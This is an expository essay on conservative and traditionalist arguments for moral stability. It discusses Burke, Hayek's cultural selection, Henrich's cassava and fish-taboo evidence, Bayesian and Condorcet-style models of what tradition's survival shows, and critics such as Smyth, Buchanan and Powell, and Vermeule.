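# Conservative and traditionalist arguments for moral stability

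## What the arguments for moral stability claim

For more than two centuries, conservatives, traditionalists and communitarians (writers who trace people's identities and obligations largely to their communities) have argued that a society should be slow to give up its inherited morality. They argue that inherited norms deserve some deference, though few of them believe that old norms are always right. They also argue that people who replace these norms quickly and on a large scale tend to underestimate the risk. Their reasons differ and call for different kinds of evidence.

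A moral norm is a shared rule about how people ought to act, which they uphold through approval, blame or conscience. One example is the duty to care for ageing parents. Neighbours think well of a daughter who visits her father every week. Relatives blame a son who never calls, and he may feel guilty even if nobody finds out. In the preprint *There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative*, Smyth observes that people living under well-established norms mostly follow them without asking whether they should, and that resentment at breaches helps keep the norms in place.

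A tradition is a practice or body of belief that people hand down over generations and can revise along the way. Care for parents is a tradition as well as a norm. A couple who took a widowed mother into their home may have taught the duty to children who now meet it by paying for a carer and phoning on Sundays.

Moral stability means that moral norms change slowly enough for people to learn, test and rely on them. If the duty to support elderly parents weakened over three generations, families could save more, build other kinds of support and see how well the new arrangements supported people throughout old age. But if the duty disappeared within ten years, parents who had spent their savings on their children and were counting on their help would have too little time to make other plans.

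### Burke, reform and reaction

Wariness of sudden change is very old, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, most commentators date conservatism as a self-conscious position from Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke (1729–97), an Irish-born Whig politician, published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in November 1790. The book is written as a letter to a gentleman in Paris, and its full title also mentions "certain societies in London". One of these was the Revolution Society, where the minister Richard Price had preached a sermon praising events in France. Burke set out to rebut the claim that the English people had three rights: to choose their own rulers, to dismiss them for misconduct, and to form a government for themselves.

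Burke did not rule out removing a king, but he wrote that dethroning one is a question "of dispositions, and of means, and of probable consequences", which no list of rights can settle. He took a similar view of government in general. He argued that once people accept any limit on each person's right to govern himself, the design of a constitution becomes a matter of convenience. Designing it well, in his view, takes a deep knowledge of human nature and human needs, which a theorist cannot derive from the rights of man.

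The same reasoning led Burke to accept reform. He wrote that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of conserving itself. His models were the Restoration of 1660 and the Revolution of 1688, when England had no king and, in his account, replaced what was missing and left the rest of the state intact. In a later text of 1796, which Smyth quotes, he distinguished change, which alters the substance of a thing, from reformation, which only applies a remedy to a particular grievance. If the remedy fails, the substance is unchanged. For example, if daughters do all the work of caring for their parents, a reformer of this kind will press the sons to do their share. Someone who reconstructs from abstract principle will instead ask what any adult owes any other and rebuild the family's duties from the answer.

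A reactionary, unlike a conservative, wants to restore an earlier order or to defend authority as such. The usual example is the Savoyard writer Joseph de Maistre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the historian Peter Viereck's view that Burke opposed the revolutionaries for the sake of traditional liberties, while de Maistre opposed them for the sake of traditional authority. Burke's career supports this view. Bourke (2018), in *What is conservatism?*, describes an opposition politician who worked to cut the patronage of the crown, pressed for control of the East India Company and defended armed resistance to despotic rule in America and India. Bourke finds that Burke had four specific objections to the French revolutionaries: they rejected long possession as a ground of authority, put all property in doubt by seizing church wealth, endangered social life by their hostility to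 Christianity, and were gathering in one assembly the powers that a mixed government divides.

Burke believed that the French monarchy could have reformed itself when it summoned the Estates General in 1789. Alexis de Tocqueville, who shared much of his dislike of the Revolution, disagreed because absolute monarchy had already swept away the institutions a reformer would have needed. Their disagreement suggests that Burke's advice applies only where something remains that is worth repairing and can be repaired. Thomas Paine and Mary Wollstonecraft went further in their criticism. Paine objected that the Parliament of 1688 had no right to bind the living, just as no generation has a right to own the next. Wollstonecraft complained that Burke's principles would protect any custom that ignorance and self-interest had established.

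Most of this concerns constitutions rather than moral norms, but the reasoning extends easily to them. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, reads Burke as fearing most for "manners", the informal habits of conduct that supported property, law, commerce and liberty across Europe and that the revolutionaries hardly noticed.

### The sceptical argument and the knowledge argument

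Conservatives often conflate two arguments. In *Conservatism*, a doctoral thesis on tradition as a source of moral knowledge, Burns (2020) separates them and finds both in Burke.

The sceptical argument is that we know too little about society to predict what large moral changes will do. Burns cites the political theorist Marquez, who holds that we know little about the effects of our basic institutions or their alternatives, and that both our diagnoses of social problems and our remedies are likely to be mistaken. Suppose a government offers every old person a place in a good care home and announces that adult children owe their parents nothing further. Officials can estimate the cost of the beds, but they will find it much harder to predict whether brothers and sisters would stay in touch, whether people would have fewer children, or who would notice that an old man had stopped eating.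 On this argument, tradition is what Burns calls a "second best" option. People who knew more might design something better, but the burden of proof lies on those who think they already can.

According to the knowledge argument, which is bolder, inherited norms contain knowledge about how to live that individuals could not work out alone. Its defenders usually mean practical knowledge, which Burns illustrates with an example from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Someone who cannot cook may be unable to produce a meal even with a recipe, the ingredients, the equipment and every rule of cookery. She will learn by watching a competent cook and practising. Traditionalists think that much of morality is like this. For example, a man knows how to help his proud father wash without humiliating him because he once saw his mother do it for her own father, though neither could write down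 all that the skill involves. Burke's image of a common "bank" of reason and the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that successful rules outlast their rivals are also part of this argument.

Burns is not satisfied with either argument as it stands. People can also state some of their moral beliefs, such as that everyone is entitled to a fair trial. Many hold this belief only because their society's traditions require it, yet it seems odd to deny that they know it. Skill does not explain this knowledge, and scepticism implies that they don't have it. Burns proposes that deferring to tradition is a reliable way to form moral beliefs in some societies, because cultural evolution tends to produce traditions that meet the demands of morality. The proposal therefore depends on whether cultural evolution has this tendency, and in which societies.

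A sceptic can defend an old norm without thinking it is any good, because the sceptical argument is only that replacing it is risky. Better forecasting would therefore weaken that argument. The knowledge argument requires a past in which people tried the norm and could have corrected it, so it gives little support to a rule that somebody imposed twenty years ago. It would also survive some improvement in forecasting, since forecasters might still not know what the norm contains. The two arguments are harder to combine than conservative writers tend to assume. If Marquez is right that we hardly know what our existing institutions do, a defender of those institutions cannot simply declare them wise. The defender has to maintain that the wisdom lies in the practice and that observers cannot read it off, and then has to find some other sign that it is there.

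Three other arguments do not rest on ignorance or hidden knowledge. The argument from existing value is that people have a reason to keep a good thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something slightly better. The argument from reasoning within a tradition, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed most fully, is that people need the standards of some particular tradition to reason about morality at all. The argument from social order is that a society needs a shared morality to hold together, whatever the merits of its individual norms.

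### A view about change or a view about the good

Procedural conservatism is the view that change should be cautious, made in small steps, and in answer to actual faults. Substantive conservatism is a view about what is good, for instance that family, religion or a hierarchy of authority makes lives go well. In a society where children have always looked after their parents, the two views lead to the same advice. They conflict in a society where public care homes have done this work for three generations and most people are content with them. There, a procedural conservative will defend the homes, while a substantive conservative who believes that care belongs in the family will campaign against them and may want to move fast.

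O'Hara uses a test of this form to tell the two apart, and adds the real example of written constitutions. A written constitution is the foundation of political life in the United States but would be an innovation in Britain, so we should expect procedural conservatives in the two countries to disagree about whether to have one. He also reports a suggestion from the theorists Brennan and Hamlin that someone may share non-conservatives' values and attitudes and differ from them only in beliefs about the facts.

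The procedural view faces an obvious objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conservative who takes every standard from the surrounding society will advise a fascist state that works tolerably well to make small improvements by fascist standards. James Mill mocked Burke on this point, saying that evil had only to exist to earn Burke's reverence. One reply is that conservatism applies only where there is a living tradition capable of gradual change, which a totalitarian state lacks. This answers Mill, but it requires a judgment about which societies are in good order, which a procedure alone does not supply.

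### Whether there is one doctrine

O'Hara thinks the procedural version, which he calls "adjectival", is the only genuine one. He bases it on two principles. The knowledge principle is that society is so complex, and changes so constantly along with its members, that both data and theories about it are highly uncertain. The change principle is that people typically undervalue the present state of society and cannot fully know an innovation's effects in advance. Change therefore risks destroying beneficial norms and may not achieve its aim, so it should be incremental, reversible where possible, and rigorously evaluated before each further step.

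Uncertainty alone does not favour waiting, because a reform's unforeseen effects might be good. O'Hara's argument therefore depends heavily on his second principle, that people undervalue society as it is. He argues that reformers with a single aim will always find it missing from a complex society, and will compare the faults they can see with a future whose faults nobody has yet been able to discover. This temptation is real, but the argument does not establish how often people give in to it, or how often they make the opposite mistake and overrate what they are used to.

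The political theorist Martin Beckstein objected that this sort of caution is mere risk aversion. His example is Hilda, a communist who joins a conservative party because she expects her own party's policies to fail and delay the revolution. O'Hara answers that Hilda acts because she is certain where society should go, so she accepts neither of his principles. He also denies that his conservative must always resist change. Where conditions are terrible, as in Syria in 2016, there is less to lose, and even radical change may be welcome. He says that in Britain around 1980, both Margaret Thatcher's early reforms and the resistance to them within her party could count as conservative. The two principles shape how a conservative argues but don't determine which policy to choose.

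Bourke doubts that conservatism is a single doctrine. Supporters of nearly every political programme want to preserve something, and he quotes the sociologist Robert Michels, who remarked in 1930 that the Bolsheviks had become as conservative as the tsarists before them. If conservatism also requires change to be gradual, reforming liberals and socialists qualify too, while the German "conservative revolutionaries" of the years after 1918 do not. Bourke also questions the doctrine's pedigree, drawing on the historian Emily Jones to note that British Conservatives adopted Burke as a founder only in the mid-1880s. O'Hara's principles answer the first objection, since they require particular reasons for caution and not just a wish to preserve. They do much less to explain what people who have called themselves conservatives had in common. Historians want to know this, but it isn't needed to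 judge whether the reasons are good.

Smyth takes up Bourke's challenge with the most coherent definition of conservatism he can find, that all political reasons are reasons to preserve the essential elements of well-established institutions and to reform the peripheral ones. He then argues that nobody can believe it, because established norms conflict. Jewish communities once had both a strict prohibition of work on the sabbath and a settled practice of helping neighbours in dire need, which was work. Both norms were established, so appealing to what was established could not decide between them. If conservatives instead seek to preserve only good institutions, they face a second problem. A society whose institutions are ruined, like those of Western Europe in 1945, has urgent reasons to build new ones, and these are not reasons to preserve anything. If conservatives accept those reasons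 as well, Smyth thinks their view contains nothing a revolutionary socialist would reject.

Smyth's target is a comprehensive doctrine, which O'Hara does not offer; O'Hara's conservatives take their values from elsewhere. The two disagree mainly about caution. Smyth regards the fear of unforeseen consequences as an empirical hunch that any liberal might share, and a poor one, given the success of such deep changes as the education of women. O'Hara counts it as a merit that people of any party can weigh the argument. Smyth's examples show that the presumption against change can be wrong, and that obeying it would sometimes have meant a great loss, but they are too few to show how deep changes usually turn out. Smyth also grants that people have a conservative reason to keep their shared institutions, namely that these are the ones they have. He denies only that such reasons could ever be the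 whole of politics. A woman whose duty to her parents conflicts with an equally settled duty to her children needs some other reason to choose between them, because both duties are old.

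## How surviving norms could carry tested knowledge

The knowledge argument needs an explanation of how a norm could contain knowledge that none of its followers put there. Most of its defenders appeal to cultural selection, in which some norms spread or last because of their effects on the people or groups that hold them. If cultural selection works well, an old norm has survived a long series of trials, and its followers benefit from trials they never saw.

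### How cultural selection works

Suppose there are a dozen villages in dry country. In some, adult children must feed and house their aged parents, and in the others old people fend for themselves. Nobody planned the difference, which may go back to one founder's affection for her mother. Then a once-in-fifty-years drought strikes. In the villages that look after their old, somebody remembers a distant spring that kept running last time, and fewer people die. Some neighbours copy the customs of the villages that did well. Other villages empty, and families from the luckier ones settle the land, bring the duty with them and teach it to children who have never seen a drought. A century later everyone in the district supports their parents, and if a visitor asks why, they say that the ancestors would be angry otherwise.

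For knowledge to accumulate here, the villages had to have different norms, those norms had to affect how the villages fared, the better norm had to spread by imitation or displacement, and later generations had to keep it. The drought could not have changed which custom survived if every village had followed the same one, and the duty would have been gone before the next drought if each generation had thrown out its parents' rules.

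People who learn by imitation can rarely tell which of the things others do are worth copying. Burns, drawing on the scientists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, describes two shortcuts. People copy those who are successful or prestigious, since it is easier to see who is doing well than to work out why, and they copy what most people around them do. They also learn from adults other than their parents. Aka boys, for example, learn most of their hunting from their fathers, but when crossbows first arrived, few fathers could use them, and many boys learned from other men.

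The same shortcuts also spread bad practices. On the Pacific island of Pohnpei, men gain prestige by bringing enormous yams to certain feasts, so those who want prestige work hard to grow them, although this is an inefficient way to produce food. Boyd and Richerson think such waste is a drawback of being able to learn flexibly from many people with little effort.

Selection can work on individuals or on groups. If hunting deer with spears works better than setting snares, families who use spears will raise more children and teach them to use spears. But a rule that people must share warnings about a dangerous predator may help the group more than the person who stops to give the warning. Many moral norms likewise ask some people to make sacrifices for others, and a group can benefit from these norms even if the people who make the sacrifices do not.

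### Hayek's version

Hayek gives the best-known defence of inherited rules on these lines in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He argues against the "constructivist" rationalism he traces back to Descartes, which holds that institutions serve human purposes only if somebody designed them to. Hayek thinks this is largely false. In his account, people first adopted many practices by accident or for unrelated reasons, and the practices lasted because they helped the groups that had them prevail over others. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* adds that he meant cultural evolution, not selection by war.

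Hayek connects this to the limits of what anyone can know. In a small band, people see more or less the same events and can act on them together. In a society of millions, each person knows only a tiny fraction of the facts that determine whether their plans succeed. People manage because they follow rules that have adapted to those facts. A merchant can order timber from a stranger without knowing anything about the stranger's debts, family or temper, because the merchant can rely on a general rule of keeping promises. Hayek did not expect science to remove this ignorance, because science supplies general theories, not the particular facts scattered among millions of people.

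In his last major work, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek said more about which rules he meant. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, explains that they were mainly rules about property, honesty, contract, trade and privacy. Hayek thought people often resent these rules because they restrain instincts that had served people well in small groups, such as solidarity with companions and hostility to strangers. He thought the rules spread anyway because the groups that kept them grew in wealth and numbers.

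Caldwell lists three common criticisms of Hayek. Hayek seems to leave little room for deliberate improvement. His reliance on group selection fits badly with his own view that social scientists should explain events through the actions of individuals. Biologists had also largely given up on group selection. This last criticism is now somewhat weaker because, as Burns reports, biologists and philosophers have revived the idea. Groups can also differ in culture more easily than in genes, because imitation and punishment make the members of each group alike.

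Hayek claimed less for the surviving rules than his admirers sometimes do. He argued that a society of millions could not feed itself without them, which may well be true even of unfair rules. *The Moral Glue*, Reason's review of the book, quotes him as denying that the traditions selected in this way are necessarily good. Caldwell finds a similar warning in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), that people may be no more satisfied after social evolution than before it.

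Hayek also refused to call himself a conservative. In the essay *Why I am Not a Conservative*, he grants that there is a strong case for changing institutions slowly, and he credits reactionary writers, including de Maistre, with understanding how language, law and morals grow without a designer. But he complains that conservatives admire this growth only in the past. When the same process produces something new, they fear it and ask the government to stop it. He argues that conservatives can slow a society down but get dragged along because they have no other direction to offer. Hayek also disliked their trust in authority, their willingness to impose their own moral views, and their habit of rejecting well-supported discoveries, such as the theory of evolution, because they feared the moral consequences.

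Hayek's complaint about fearing new growth follows from his theory. Cultural selection needs variation, and a government that enforces the norms that have succeeded so far makes every village alike, so no new norms are tested. Someone who defends old norms because they were tested therefore has a reason to let other people test new ones. Still, *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* reports that critics often argue the theory has conservative rather than liberal implications. It gives a dissenter little encouragement, since it implies that she probably doesn't understand the rule she is breaking. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, another review of *The Fatal Conceit*, recommends the book as a plea for intellectual modesty but finds it of little help to a person deciding how to act. At most, the theory seems to imply that a society should permit many small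 experiments and expect most of them to fail.

### Cassava, fish and causal opacity

Hayek offered little direct evidence that people follow useful practices without understanding them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supplied some in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His best-known case is cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. This reduces the cyanide to a safe level, but the Tukanoans do not give that as their reason, and prepare cassava this way because their parents did.

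A cook could hardly discover for herself why the full method is needed. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting, while chronic poisoning takes years to appear. Because the full method works, she has probably never seen a case. If she left out the dull steps as an experiment, she would save hours of work, find that the food tasted fine, and slowly poison her family. Henrich notes that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in parts of Africa. This supports his claim that the method is hard to invent. It also shows that cultural selection can be slow, since several centuries of illness have not spread a good method everywhere.

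His second case comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures, including sharks and moray eels. In a 2010 paper, Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that the taboos cover the species most likely to cause fish poisoning. They estimated that the taboos cut a woman's risk of poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. Women learned the taboos from their families and from locally respected women, as theories of cultural selection predict. When the researchers asked for reasons, some women said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. The estimates come from observing a small population, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the match between the taboos and the toxins is unlikely to be a coincidence.

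Both cases show causal opacity, meaning that a practice works although its followers cannot say how. Refuting the reasons people give for a practice therefore does not show that it is useless. Shark does not give babies rough skin, but the taboo on eating it still protects them. However, useless practices are just as hard for their followers to explain. The Henrichs found that some of the Fijian taboos had no protective effect, and women on Yasawa had no way of telling which ones. People's inability to explain a practice is therefore not evidence that it works.

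These cases are also easier to judge than most moral ones. Researchers could measure cyanide and toxins, the danger had stayed the same for generations, and everyone agrees that poisoning a baby is bad. Researchers can't measure whether a daughter owes obedience to her father, and people who disagree about that duty will often disagree about what counts as a good result.

### Burns's reliability argument

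Burns tries to connect survival to morality through human needs. He claims that cultural evolution tends to produce traditions that help a group's members survive and reproduce. Members can do so only if many of their needs are met, so traditions will tend to meet those needs. By needs he means whatever people require to attain what is objectively good for them, including bodily needs such as food and health, psychological needs such as company and self-respect, and social needs such as cooperation and justice. Meeting a need promotes something good, and promoting something good ordinarily makes an action right, so rules that help to meet needs will often be morally sound.

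He then turns to process reliabilism, the theory that a true belief can count as knowledge if it came from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. People with good eyesight know what is in front of them even if they cannot explain how vision works. Likewise, if most of a society's traditions are morally sound, a woman who believes she should support her parents because those traditions require it has formed her belief reliably. She may then know that she has this duty even if she cannot argue for it, provided her belief is not true just by luck.

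Burns admits that philosophy cannot settle which societies this holds in. Someone would have to count a society's good and bad traditions, and he has not done so. His argument is weakest where it infers from a group's survival that it meets its members' needs. A group must meet enough of those needs to keep going, but it need not meet every need or provide for every member. People can farm, trade and raise children for centuries while one class does the worst work and has no say in how it lives. Burns lists self-respect and free choice among the needs, but a group can survive much longer without them than without food.

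### How much evidence survival provides

A small calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dispute more exact. Suppose that before learning a norm's age, someone thinks it equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, so that the probability of its being beneficial is 0.5. Suppose also that a beneficial norm survives each generation with probability 0.95 and a harmful one with probability 0.90. The odds that a norm is beneficial after *n* generations are then the starting odds, which are 1, multiplied by (0.95/0.90) to the power *n*. Starting with a thousand norms of each kind gives these results:

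| Generations | Beneficial norms left | Harmful norms left | Probability that a survivor is beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 599 | 349 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 358 | 122 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 129 | 15 | 0.90 |

A single generation of survival raises the estimate only to 0.51, so a norm's survival since last century is very weak evidence in its favor. Survival for forty generations, or about a thousand years, raises the estimate much more. Unlike Condorcet's jury theorem, which pools many people's judgments, this argument does not require anyone in the past to have thought about the norm's merits.

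The estimate depends on the gap between the two survival rates. If harmful norms survive each generation with probability 0.94, forty generations raise the estimate only to about 0.60. If powerful people preserve both kinds of norm equally well, the estimate stays at 0.5 however old the norm is. If those who profit from harmful norms protect them enough to raise their survival probability to 0.97, the estimate falls to about 0.30 over the same period, and great age becomes a reason for suspicion. The estimate also depends on the starting point, and a sceptic who begins at 0.2 reaches only 0.68 after forty generations.

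The rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would probably require first deciding which norms are good. The calculation also assumes that each norm survives or fails independently. In practice, norms come in bundles, and a harmful one can last because it is tied to helpful ones. For example, if irrigation makes a village successful, its marriage rules may spread along with its irrigation methods.

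### Whether norms that last are morally good

In the calculation, "beneficial" has to mean more likely to survive, which may not mean morally good. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose objections Burns discusses, argue that selection can favour norms that treat outsiders as worth less than members, because such norms can help a group compete. They also point to norms that serve an elite. The Indian caste system lasted although it harmed most of the people who lived under it. In several former colonies, criminal justice systems that settlers built to protect themselves and their property now serve a new ruling class. Elites can pay people to defend such arrangements or force them to comply, and those who suffer may come to believe in the arrangements.

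A conservative can reply that even an elite needs a working society, and that rules which leave most people hungry or at war with one another will ruin the group that keeps them. This is a reasonable reply about the worst rules, but it does not cover rules that keep the peace while distributing burdens unfairly. Much of what people have called injustice is of this kind.

Punishment raises a separate difficulty. In a 1992 mathematical model, Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilize cooperation in a large group, but can also stabilize almost any other behavior. Suppose a village requires everyone to wear a heavy wool collar in summer, and punishes both those who refuse and those who fail to punish them. Each villager then does best to wear the collar and help enforce the rule, even if they would all be happier without it. Maintaining the rule may take little effort because hardly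 anyone breaks it.

Conservatives reply that if the collar does enough damage, people will leave for neighbouring villages, or the village will lose out to its neighbours and copy them. This requires neighbours without the collar and harm large enough to affect how the villages fare. A norm that makes people miserable without making them fewer or poorer could last indefinitely. The model shows that such norms are possible, but not how common they are.

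Footbinding suggests that harmful norms can also survive for a long time. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Gerry Mackie notes that the practice lasted for about a thousand years in China and then disappeared within a generation. A thousand years is about forty generations, so someone who knew only its age and accepted the rates in the table would have put the probability that it was beneficial at 0.90. Mackie argues that it persisted because a family that left its daughter's feet unbound would damage her chances of marrying as long as other families went on binding. Reformers broke the pattern by persuading parents to pledge together that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women whose feet were bound.

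The harm of footbinding was clear to mothers, who had been through it themselves, but no mother could act on that knowledge by herself. Duelling was similar, according to Buchanan and Powell, because many men who fought thought it wrong but feared the disgrace of refusing. Cultural selection is supposed to preserve what people have learned from experience, but in these cases it preserved practices that many of them had learned to dread.

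Burns agrees that footbinding, caste and duelling were wrong, and he adds slavery and apartheid. He first replies that a list of bad traditions does not show that most traditions are bad. This is correct and consistent with the calculation, in which fifteen of the 144 norms left after forty generations are harmful. But a list of good traditions would not show that most are good, either. He also replies that conservatives never claimed that cultural evolution yields the best possible rules, only rules that are good enough. That corrects an exaggeration in the objection but does little to address norms that are worse than having no norm at all.

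Burns's third reply is that critics overcount bad traditions because they assume morality requires the same of everyone. Among the Na of south-western China, couples traditionally live apart. A man visits his partner at night and returns to his mother's household before sunrise, and children grow up with their mother's relatives. In India, three generations of a family have often shared a home. Burns thinks both arrangements meet universal needs for family ties and for stable ways of raising children, so both can be right for the people who live by them. But he holds that a practice is wrong everywhere if it frustrates a universal need, as female genital mutilation frustrates the need for health.

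The examples are persuasive, but they reduce the need to defer to tradition. To distinguish Na households from footbinding, Burns asks whether each practice meets people's needs, and he can answer that without knowing how old either practice is. A critic of a custom can ask the same question. Deference may still help when the answer is unclear, as it often is. But even if most traditions are sound, that is only weak support for deferring to a disputed one, because people don't choose which traditions to dispute at random. Nobody campaigns against the duty to feed one's children, for example. Norms that draw sustained complaint are probably bad more often than other norms, so a person who defers to them can't assume they are as reliable as tradition as a whole.

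Changes in the environment also weaken the evidence. A duty to nurse one's parents at home may have suited a society in which few people lived for years with dementia and most families had a daughter who did no paid work. If conditions changed two generations ago, and success under the old conditions is no evidence of success under the new ones, only those two generations count, and the estimate falls to 0.53 however old the norm is. Buchanan and Powell give the related example of people's readiness to follow aggressive leaders in a crisis, which may have helped small bands hunt and fight but is dangerous when the leaders command modern armies.

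Conservatives answer that a living tradition changes as its circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian J. G. A. Pocock, who describes custom as "constantly being subjected to the test of experience". Caldwell notes that Hayek thought cultural evolution fast enough to overwhelm genetic evolution. But that speed has to be judged against how long harm takes to appear. A family that stops nursing a father at home can see within months whether he is eating properly, but may need thirty years to find out whether children who never helped a grandparent will help their own parents.

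Some traditions are also much younger than they look. In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger collected examples of practices that people had recently created or given a false history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the kilt, which Sir Walter Scott reinvented for George IV's visit to Edinburgh in 1822. Hobsbawm's examples include the Christmas Eve carol service at King's College, Cambridge. He argued that a false history gives a practice the authority of precedent, and that people sometimes invent one to support an unequal social order.

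Burns replies that a practice with a forged history is not a genuine tradition, and that typical traditions, such as the common law or parliamentary procedure, did evolve. The first point is fair as a definition, but it doesn't help someone who cannot tell a forged history from a real one. The second rests on a few favorable examples. On the figures used above, a norm that is four generations old but believed to be forty has a 0.55 probability of being beneficial, not 0.90. Anyone who defends a norm by its age therefore needs evidence of that age from someone other than the people who want to keep it.

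## Pooling the judgment of many generations

Burke warned against leaving people to live on their "private stock of reason". He suspected that each person's stock is small, and that individuals would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". On the most natural reading, this bank holds judgments that people reached by thinking, whereas cultural selection can preserve a good norm that nobody ever thought about. A woman who nursed her father considered whether she owed it to him, decided that she did, and brought up her children to think so too. Her opinion is weak evidence on its own, since she knew only one family and one village. But if most people in twenty generations considered the same duty and reached the same conclusion, someone who rejects it after a month's thought is disagreeing with millions of people.

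Unlike selection, pooling could work in a single isolated society, provided its members judged the norm and could have given it up. It suits norms that people can assess from their own lives, such as keeping promises or sharing work fairly. It gives no reason to trust the Tukanoan method of preparing cassava, because no cook could judge whether the last two days of waiting mattered.

Ferejohn (2010), writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that Burke's position is an obvious case of an argument from many minds. Burke's text gives some ground for this doubt. Just before the sentence about the bank, Burke says that the English cherish their prejudices "because they are prejudices", and cherish them more the longer they have lasted and the more widely they prevail. By a prejudice he meant a settled opinion held without working out the reasons for it. Anyone who believes in pooled judgment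 will also care about an opinion's age and wide acceptance, but people who held it without reflection may have contributed no judgment of their own.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about when a crowd of slightly reliable people becomes very reliable. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also statistically independent, so learning that one of them was right tells us nothing about the next. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states the result, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters *n*, that probability is

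P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

Suppose each judge has a 55 per cent chance of being right. A majority of three judges is then right about 57 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. But if each judge has only a 45 per cent chance, a majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. Adding judges magnifies whatever tendency people already have, so a large number of judges is not evidence that people tended to be right about the norm in question.

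Condorcet recognized that voters can do worse than chance, and he wrote that only their prejudices could explain it. Sunstein (2007), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, points out the irony that Burke had praised prejudice as a kind of wisdom. If most people in a slave society were slightly more likely than not to misjudge slavery, polling more of them would have made a wrong majority answer more likely.

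The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which some philosophers deny for moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption does not require a grand theory of moral truth. A standard that a society had already constructed for itself would be enough, as long as it did not depend on the vote. Someone who thinks there are no correct answers cannot use Condorcet's theorem to defend tradition, or say that tradition got the answers wrong.

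### What happens when the judges are not independent

Members of a tradition rarely judge independently, because they grew up with the same stories, heard the same sermons and learned the same words for right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such common causes make people's errors coincide even if they don't influence each other's votes. Voting in secret does not prevent this when all the voters have read the same misleading book or consulted the same AI model.

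A rough formula shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Then *n* judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. When judges err together, the share who are right varies more from one question to the next, and the formula gives the number of independent judges whose share would vary as much. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 judges count as 101/11, or about nine. A majority of nine independent judges who are each right with probability 0.55 is right about 62 per cent of the time, not 84. Further generations add almost nothing, because at this correlation even a million judges count as just under ten.

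Nobody has measured *r* for a moral tradition, and the formula assumes that *r* is the same for every pair of judges, which isn't true of any real society. Still, it shows that a small amount of shared influence can cancel most of the advantage of having many judges.

More refined versions of the theorem lead to a similar conclusion. If everyone relies on the same evidence, even a huge crowd can be no more reliable than that evidence. If the evidence points the right way on 70 moral questions out of 100 and the wrong way on the other 30, the majority in a very large crowd will be right on about 70, and adding more people will not change that. For centuries, people who met few educated women had evidence that seemed to show women could not do learned work. More observers with the same evidence would not have corrected the mistake.

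### Sunstein's case and Vermeule's objections

The most thorough debate about pooled judgment comes from American constitutional law, where judges must decide how much weight to give long-standing practice. Sunstein's *Burkean Minimalism* (2006) describes judges who decide cases narrowly, respect established practices and distrust moral theories, including their own. Such a judge would hesitate to remove the words "under God" from the Pledge of Allegiance, which had included them for over fifty years when some parents objected. Sunstein thinks the approach is strongest where traditions are generally just or at least acceptable, where federal judges are poor at building theories, and where reading the Constitution as its ratifiers understood it would have intolerable results.

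Sunstein developed the idea in *A Constitution of Many Minds* (2009). According to *Courts of Many Minds* (2011), which tests the book's claims against Condorcet's theorem, he finds a many-minds argument behind three approaches to the Constitution. Traditionalists rely on the minds of the past, populists on those of the general public, and cosmopolitans on those of foreign courts. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Sunstein's book presents respect for accumulated tradition as a way to improve the Constitution in small steps, without deep theories of liberty or equality.

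In *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* (2007), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that the argument undermines itself, a problem he calls the "Burkean paradox". A judge who follows precedent because earlier judges probably knew better adds no judgment of her own. If her successors do the same, a line of fifty decisions may contain the thinking of only the first two or three judges. Each judge acts sensibly, but together they add little independent judgment, and later generations mistake the length of the line for wide agreement.

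Economists call this an informational cascade. In a simple model, suppose each person has private evidence that points the right way 55 per cent of the time. Each one sees what everyone before decided, goes with the balance of the evidence, and tosses a coin if it is even. Before long, the earlier decisions outweigh anyone's private evidence and everyone copies them. However many people join, the group settles on the right answer only about 57 per cent of the time, which is about as often as a majority of three independent judges would be right.

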